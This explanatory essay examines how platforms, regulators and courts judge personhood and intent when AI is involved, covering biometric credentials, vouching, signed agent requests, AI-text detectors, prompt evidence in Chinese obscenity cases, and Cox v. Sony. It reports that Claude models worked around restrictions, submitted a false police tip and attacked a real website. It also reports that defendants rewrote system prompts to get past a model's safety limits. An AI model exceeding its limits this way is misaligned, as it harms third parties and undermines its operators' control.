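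Several regulators have objected to World's methods. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later, a Kenyan court ordered it to delete its data because it had induced people to consent by offering cryptocurrency. The Philippine regulator similarly found "undue influence" in October 2025, and the company replied that it does not "store, sell, or purchase biometric data" (Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025)). Thailand ordered it to delete 1.2 million scans, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025). Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation and Tools for Humanity's Biometric Data Operations* reports that an order to close the operation in Colombia became final in June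 2026.

The payments that troubled these regulators may also make resale more likely, because they attract people to whom a small sum matters a lot and who may have no use for the credential itself.

### Privacy and the freedom to refuse

Critics can object to personhood credentials even if the cryptography works. People who criticise a government or hide from a violent relative must believe that they are anonymous before they will speak, and few of them can inspect a zero-knowledge proof. If the credential relies on an iris scan and that scan is stolen, they also can't change their iris as they would a password.

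People may also lose the choice to stay out. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman wants your eyeball* (2025) argues that if World convinces enough people, others could have "little choice" but to enrol. Once most accounts carry a badge, readers may dismiss those without one as bots. A hostile government could then silence its critics by refusing them credentials, without deleting their posts. Because a ban would follow a person from account to account, someone a platform bans by mistake could not start again.

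Adler and colleagues acknowledge most of these dangers. To address the fear of tracing, they propose a technical design in which the issuer keeps as little information as possible and learns nothing when someone uses a credential. They suggest having several issuers, including some that use no biometrics, to reduce the power of each. Platforms could avoid excluding people by asking for credentials only for extra features, not for basic access. Adler and colleagues also argue that the alternative may be worse, because a platform overwhelmed by AI-run accounts may demand passports from everyone. The IDScan breach illustrates the risk of doing so.

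The technical answer is convincing for a system that meets both requirements, although a website may still identify people through their browsers or other tracking. The answer about exclusion is weaker. Each platform decides what counts as an extra feature, and a writer whose posts reach nobody without a badge has little choice but to get one. A credential is easiest to justify where the number of people matters. In the British consultation on disposable vapes, where most responses were fraudulent, limiting each person to one response would have helped a great deal. A credential is harder to justify for publishing an argument, because readers can assess the argument without knowing how many people are behind it.

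### Account age and track record

A platform that does not want to identify its users can judge each account by its history. It might let new accounts post twice a day and relax the limit after six months without complaints. Mail providers are similarly cautious with new domains. An honest user only has to wait out the limit once, but a spammer who loses an account has to spend months establishing another.

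An attacker can avoid the wait by stealing or buying an established account. The University of Cambridge reports that small sellers trade in existing accounts and also "farm" accounts, creating them and keeping them active to sell later. Its index covers only the codes for new accounts, so it doesn't give prices for established accounts.

Waiting is also a poor test of whether accounts belong to different people. Douceur's puzzles work, to the extent that they do, because a machine busy with one puzzle has less power left for another, but an attacker can let 1,000 accounts age at the same time. The work of making each account look active used to limit the attacker. If an AI agent writes five posts a day for each account at a hundredth of a cent per post, a year's history costs about 18 cents per account, less than the phone verification did.

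Attackers were patiently building false reputations before they had AI to help them. In March 2024 a programmer discovered a hidden flaw in XZ Utils, a compression program included in many Linux systems. An account called Jia Tan had planted it after contributing useful work for more than two years and becoming one of the project's maintainers. Several other accounts, which investigators suspect were fake, had urged the original maintainer to accept help. Adler and colleagues suggest, in a scenario they call speculative, that AI agents could build many such false histories, since they can be more patient than people and pursue more schemes at once.

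An account's history is better evidence if it includes things the owner could not produce alone. A freelancer's 40 completed jobs for paying clients are better evidence than 4,000 comments. But an attacker with many accounts can hire himself and leave himself good reviews, paying only the platform's commission because the rest of the money returns to him. The platform still has to check whether the clients are independent of the freelancer.

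Relying on account history is hardest on newcomers. A 17-year-old's first account looks the same as a spammer's replacement account. So does the new account of someone who abandoned an old one to escape a stalker.

### Vouching

Vouching lets a newcomer rely on someone else's track record. Since 2004, arXiv has generally required an author who is new to a field to get an endorsement from someone who has already published enough papers in that field on arXiv. The endorser confirms that the paper's author and subject belong there, but does not review the paper. In January 2026 arXiv tightened the rule, and a university email address alone no longer qualifies a new author.

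Open-source software projects began using public trust lists in the same period, largely in response to AI-written code. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that keeps a project's list in a plain text file. Maintainers add people they trust and can also denounce people they don't. Each project decides what people no one has vouched for may do, and it can accept another project's list so that contributors trusted there don't have to earn trust again.

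False members can multiply quickly in a network where everyone who has been vouched for can vouch for others. Suppose every member, including new ones, may vouch for three newcomers a month. One corrupt member invents three people, and the next month all four vouch for three more each. The corrupt member controls 4 identities after one month, including their own, 16 after two and 4,096 after six. If only members chosen by the maintainers can vouch, and the corrupt member is one of them, that person can add only 18 false members in six months.

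Requiring several members to vouch for each newcomer helps until the attacker has that many accounts inside, as Douceur's third result implies. A network can also hold members responsible for the people they vouch for and, when one fake member misbehaves, remove everyone the same person admitted. That limits the damage, but it punishes honest people who asked the wrong member to vouch for them. Shared lists carry a similar risk. If five projects accept one another's lists, one careless maintainer can admit an attacker to all five, and one angry maintainer can get a contributor shut out of them.

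Being held responsible also makes people cautious about vouching. A professor who endorses a stranger gains almost nothing if the paper is good and may lose the right to endorse if it is bad, so the safe choice is to vouch only for students and colleagues. A capable researcher in a country with few arXiv authors may therefore find nobody willing to endorse them, even though a careless researcher in a large department has no trouble. AI makes the problem worse because anyone can now produce a polite, well-informed request for endorsement with almost no effort, and an endorser who receives 50 a week may stop reading them.

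### Agents that sign their requests

The remaining checks concern software that does not pretend to be a person. When an AI agent visits a shop's website, the shop may want to know whose agent it is, but a program can put any name in the label it sends with each request.

Cryptographic signatures solve that problem much as they do for email. In Web Bot Auth, a method Cloudflare has promoted, an agent's operator publishes a public key on its own website and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent uses the private key to sign its request, along with the time and the name of the site it is visiting. The shop looks up the public key and checks the signature. Nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature, and the time limit prevents anyone from reusing an old one much later. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way.

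A shop can then keep separate counts for each operator and avoid mistaking a well-known company's many agents for a single attacker. It can also complain to the operator about a badly behaved agent or block that operator without blocking others.

But a missing signature is weak evidence, because ordinary people's browsers do not sign requests, and neither does a thief's program that imitates a browser. Signatures separate declared automation from all other traffic, and the traffic that worries the shop most is likely to be unsigned. An attacker who wants a valid signature can buy a domain for a few dollars and publish a key, though the new domain will have no reputation. It would be more effective to subscribe to a reputable agent service and give its agent a dishonest task. Shops that admit only famous operators will let that attacker in and turn away a hobbyist who runs a harmless agent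 at home.

A signature also identifies only the operator, not the customer behind the agent. Adler and colleagues describe fraudsters who openly use AI agents but invent the people the agents supposedly represent. They suggest linking each agent to a personhood credential, so a website can tell that a real person is behind it and can suspend that person's right to send agents if one does harm. A victim might still be unable to sue, because the credential does not reveal the person's name.

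Neither a signature nor a credential shows what the customer wants. A company that receives a signed request for personal data still cannot tell whether the person behind it wants to check the data or to claim compensation.

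## Evidence of intent from content, conduct and records

Investigators can get more direct evidence of purpose than a count or an identity check provides by looking at what a person told an AI system to do, what warnings the person received, or who ended up with the money. Checking whether AI wrote the text at all is cheaper and more popular.

### What an AI-text detector can prove

Early AI-text detectors were inaccurate. The one OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written text in the company's own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it six months later. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, published the same year, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them, apparently because the writers used a small range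 of common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 12%, so students could lower their risk of being flagged by using AI.

Newer detectors are much better. In Shah and Levy's study, Pangram flagged only one of the 800 court complaints from before 2023. Given that sample size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, and at that rate a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would accuse 70 innocent students. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) also tested detectors on AI text reworded by a program designed to disguise it. Pangram still caught most of it, but a rival detector missed about half or more. It is also unclear whether a detector should flag a letter if someone drafted it, had AI correct the grammar and then rewrote two paragraphs.

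Even a perfect detector could identify only AI-written text, not the writer's purpose. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who complain to a regulator are dishonest, and that 90% of them use AI, compared with 60% of honest complainants. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so learning that AI wrote a complaint raises the probability of dishonesty from 1% to about 1.5%. A mail filter that blocked all AI-written text could have let through almost half of the latest spam that Hao and colleagues studied, while blocking every AI-written message from an honest business.

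Detection is still useful where a rule prohibits AI use itself. A magazine that wants only human fiction doesn't need to know why someone sent it a generated story. But Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, writing for Schneier on Security, doubt that any editor or technology can keep telling human and machine writing apart. They describe an arms race in which both sides use the same technology for opposing purposes, as when scholars write papers with AI and reviewers use AI to evaluate them. In their view, outlets that want only human work will eventually have to limit submissions to authors they trust.

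Schneier and Sanders also argue that much AI-assisted writing is good. Rich people have always been able to hire someone to improve a job application or a letter to a politician, and well-funded scientists could pay for help with their English. AI gives everyone else the same help. They object when applicants use it to lie about their identity or experience, or when lobbyists use it to write many letters and pass them off as the opinions of separate people. Honest and deceptive uses may produce identical text. To tell them apart, a legislator has to find out whether a constituent exists and agrees with the letter, which a detector cannot establish.

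### AlienChat's prompts

The instructions someone gives an AI system are much better evidence of purpose. The most prominent case to test such evidence so far is a Chinese criminal case about AlienChat, an app that offered young people conversations with AI companions. Its two developers launched it in 2023 and connected it to language models from abroad. They wrote its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with whatever the user types. Police arrested them in April 2024 after users reported the app.

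In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted both of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced them to four years and 18 months in prison. According to *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026), the court treated phrases in the system prompt, including "explicit sexual content is allowed", as proof of the developers' intent. To establish quantity, it used a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users. Assessors classed 3,618 of the chats as obscene, and 141 of the 150 users had at least one.

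The sample is good evidence of how the app behaved. If the 150 were typical, roughly nine in ten of its 24,000 paying users had received obscene content, and there were around 580,000 obscene chats in total. But the sample can't show who wanted that content. Users may have steered the conversations, and 71% of the chats were not obscene, which fits the defence's account of an app for emotional companionship. The prompt helps show what the developers wanted because they chose its words before any user typed anything.

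The defence replied that the developers had changed the prompt only to make the characters livelier. South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* quotes a line that one developer's lawyer said was in the prompt: "dark topics and explicit sexual content are expected". That line is harder to explain as an attempt to make the characters livelier, because "expected" goes further than "allowed". The lawyer also argued that foreign models of the time tended to generate pornography anyway, that the chats were private, and that users had directed them.

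Whether the prompt caused the obscene output is a separate question from what the developers intended. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reports that the court cited evidence that the model would not have kept generating obscene content without the developers' repeated changes to the prompt. The defence asked for experiments to check this. One could run the same thousand user messages through the model with and without the disputed wording. If 29% of the replies were obscene with the wording and 2% without it, the wording would be responsible for most of the obscene replies. If the figures were 29% and 28%, the wording would have made almost no difference, although it would still show what the developers wanted.

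On 3 December 2026 a higher court in Shanghai gave the final judgment. The court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit but left both sentences as they were, according to 刘 (2026) in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, a report for Beijing News. Police, prosecutors and judges had disagreed throughout about which verb applied. Prosecutors had charged dissemination, but the first court convicted the developers of production. The news reports do not give the higher court's reasons, so it is not yet clear how much weight the court gave the prompts or how it assessed the technical objections.

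### When one click inflates the count

A second Chinese case deals with the count more directly. A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, convicted six people who had rewritten system prompts to get around a model's safety limits and then sold obscene chats and images, according to *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), an article in China's Legal Daily (法治日报).

| | AlienChat | Yuyao image service |
|---|---|---|
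| Sample | 12,495 chats | 12,500 still images |
| Obscene items in the sample | 3,618 (29%) | more than 9,000 (over 72%) |
| Reported total output | none | more than 370,000 still and 6,000 animated images |
| Money received from users | about $520,000 | about $24,000 |
| Prison sentences | 18 months and 4 years | 37 to 46 months |

The Yuyao defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the commands. The court answered that the defendants had real control over the output because users could act only within a framework the defendants had built. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge who handled the case, said that courts should punish mass generation and wide distribution severely, but make a reasonable reduction where one-click generation has inflated the quantity. She added that courts should distinguish images generated in bulk from images generated on request, and public distribution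 from closed conversations.

Such a reduction seems sensible given the figures in the table. The Yuyao service generated hundreds of thousands of images but took in less than a twentieth of AlienChat's revenue, so judging the business by its image count would make it seem much larger than it was. But Zhu did not propose a formula, so another judge who accepted the principle might still not know whether to treat 370,000 images as 37,000 or 3,700.

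### Who keeps the instructions

Both courts had the defendants' prompts, but investigators often won't. A website that receives a thousand suspicious reviews can't see what their author asked an AI model to do. The model's provider may be able to, as Anthropic could with the political influence business, but it may be in another country or may already have deleted the record. A court can order the provider to keep its logs. In May 2025 an American court told OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others. The order lasted until September and affected huge numbers of people uninvolved in the dispute.

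Someone who expects an investigation can avoid using a provider. Schneier and Sanders note that highly capable models can run on a laptop. Any logs are then on the user's own machine, where the user can delete them or choose not to keep them. A developer can also choose a model that already generates the desired content, so that the system prompt can be empty or even include an instruction to obey the law. Instructions are as easy to fake as any other text, and they are most reliable when their author did not expect anyone else to read them and the system's behaviour matches them.

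A missing log proves little, since many honest people delete their chats or use a local model for privacy. It is stronger evidence if the person deleted only the relevant week's chats, or deleted chats just after receiving a legal demand. Routine access to logs would expose intimate material. To measure AlienChat's output, assessors had to classify thousands of private conversations, many of them sexual, by people who had not been charged with anything. A narrower request, for the prompt and its history of changes, would have shown the developers' purpose without exposing any users.

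### What 163,000 notices proved

Records of warnings can also bear on intent. If a company learns that customers are using its service to break the law and keeps serving them, perhaps it wants them to break the law. The US Supreme Court considered this argument in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026.

In 2013 and 2014 Sony and other record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices alleging that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) describes Cox's 13-strike policy, which began with polite warnings and ended with disconnection. Over the two years Cox disconnected 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeal court ordered a new trial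 on damages but upheld the finding of contributory liability, meaning responsibility for helping someone else infringe.

All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable in this way only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Cox had discouraged infringement, though weakly, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes.

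For this kind of liability, the 163,000 notices prove knowledge at most, and more notices would not change that. Under the majority's test, the AlienChat prompts would be far more useful than the notices because they are specific acts by the developers. The Court found similar evidence in *Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software. The distributors had tried to attract former users of Napster, an infringing service that had shut down, and had made no attempt to filter out infringing files. Their advertising revenue also rose as more people used the software.

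Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but would have allowed courts to infer intent from knowledge in some cases, such as when a company acts while substantially certain of the consequences. She thought Cox's knowledge was too vague for that. As the law firm Procopio explains, the notices identified internet connections, not the people infringing. A family, a hostel or a café may share one connection, and Cox could not work out from 40 notices about a café which of the café's customers to suspect. On her approach, one notice that identified the infringer could be stronger evidence of intent than thousands that identified only connections.

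Ochoa criticises the majority for relying on decisions about products. A company that sells a video recorder never sees the buyer again, but Cox dealt with the same subscribers every month and could stop serving those it knew were repeat infringers. Sotomayor also warned that internet providers now have little reason to act on notices. These are serious objections to the majority's rule on liability but weaker objections to its view of evidence, since a company may keep a troublesome customer out of laziness or because it wants the subscription fee, without caring whether the customer downloads music.

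*Cox* interprets American copyright law and does not bind courts that apply other laws. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, expects lawyers to cite it in future disputes about "errant AI actors" that nobody designed to misbehave. *Cox* would help a company whose model has many lawful uses, even if the company received thousands of complaints about the model. Complaints are also easy to mass-produce. Sony's agent identified the connections by monitoring file-sharing networks, and an AI agent could do similar work for any company with a grievance, so an increase in notices may be due only to better software.

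### Acts that nobody intended

Instructions and warnings can reveal a person's purpose only if the person had one. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions that no one had intended its Claude models to take on real websites. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

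If a person had sent that tip, detectives could reasonably have suspected a cruel joke or an attempt to mislead them. They could not have learned from the text alone that it came from a model acting outside its task. An earlier set of incidents shows that repetition can also mislead. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs of a security test. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test to the real internet. Four attacks on one target would normally suggest a determined attacker, but these runs repeated the same mistake, so the last three added almost nothing to the evidence about anyone's purpose.

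The logs show that the people running the test had asked for an attack on a simulated target, which helps establish what they intended. The operators were still responsible for checking the connection, and Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would make their failure to do so the central question. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that current AI programs do not have intentions as people do. If liability always required an intention, people could escape liability by having software do the work. Ayres and Balkin therefore want the law to judge AI by objective standards, and to hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use it responsible for meeting them.

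Such a standard can require reasonable care, or in some cases make someone pay for harm even if they were careful. Alternatively, it can presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. American law makes it hard for public figures to sue, partly so that fear of lawsuits does not silence people who discuss public affairs, but a program has no such fear. They argue that the better comparison is with a defective product, for which several companies in the chain of production may be responsible.

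Under a standard of reasonable care, quantity is evidence of how much risk a company created rather than of what it intended. A company whose agents take a million actions a day should expect rare errors to happen regularly, so it should monitor its agents more closely than someone who uses an agent once a week. For the false police tip, a court could ask whether a careful company would have given the model access to public websites, and whether it would have noticed the tip within days instead of months.

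This works well for compensation and regulatory orders, but serious crimes usually require a guilty mind. A person who failed to foresee what an agent would do may owe compensation, but does not deserve the same punishment as someone who planned the harm. The presumption about foreseeable consequences is especially hard to use in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court reversed a homicide conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The jurors might have taken this to mean that they had to find intent, or that the defendant had to disprove it.

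Someone can knowingly let a harm continue without having planned it. If a shopkeeper learns that an agent has been inventing names to open accounts and lets it continue, the shopkeeper has chosen to allow the later accounts, even if the earlier ones may have been an accident. Refusing to look may not protect the shopkeeper either. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court accepted "willful blindness" as a substitute for knowledge when someone believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Switching off an agent's logs after a first complaint might qualify. Never having read them probably would not, because the Court said that negligence, and even recklessness, falls short.

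### Following the money and waiting for harm

A payment is harder to fake than text because someone has to hand over the money. A shop's competitor can generate 10,000 reviews praising the shop for almost nothing. To make it look as if the shop had paid for them, the competitor would need access to the shop's bank account or convincing false records.

A payment helps to prove purpose only if it depends on the wrongdoing. In *Cox*, the appeal court found that subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, so Cox would have earned as much if they had all stopped infringing. Subscribers with at least 20 notices did pay more for extra data, but the court noted that people also use a lot of data for lawful films and games. The Yuyao service charged for each image, so its income depended much more directly on the illegal product. Payment records are of little use when the motive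 is political or personal, as when a man has an AI agent send 500 abusive messages to his former wife.

Evidence of harm helps in some of those cases. Inventing 200 written complaints is much easier than inventing 200 customers who each have a bank record of paying the same shop for goods that never arrived. Fraudsters can still fake a loss, for instance by receiving a parcel and telling the bank that it never came. Harm alone is also weak evidence of intent. A failed delivery company and a swindler may cause the same number of people to lose money, and the Philadelphia tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person although nobody intended that.

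Both kinds of evidence arrive late. Prosecutors indicted Michael Smith, the streaming fraudster, about six years after a distributor first questioned one of his songs, and by then he had collected millions of dollars. Investigators usually need a legal order to see bank records, and money that crosses several borders can take months to trace. A spam filter has a fraction of a second to decide whether to deliver a message. It can use evidence of earlier victims' losses, but it can't wait to see whether this recipient loses money.
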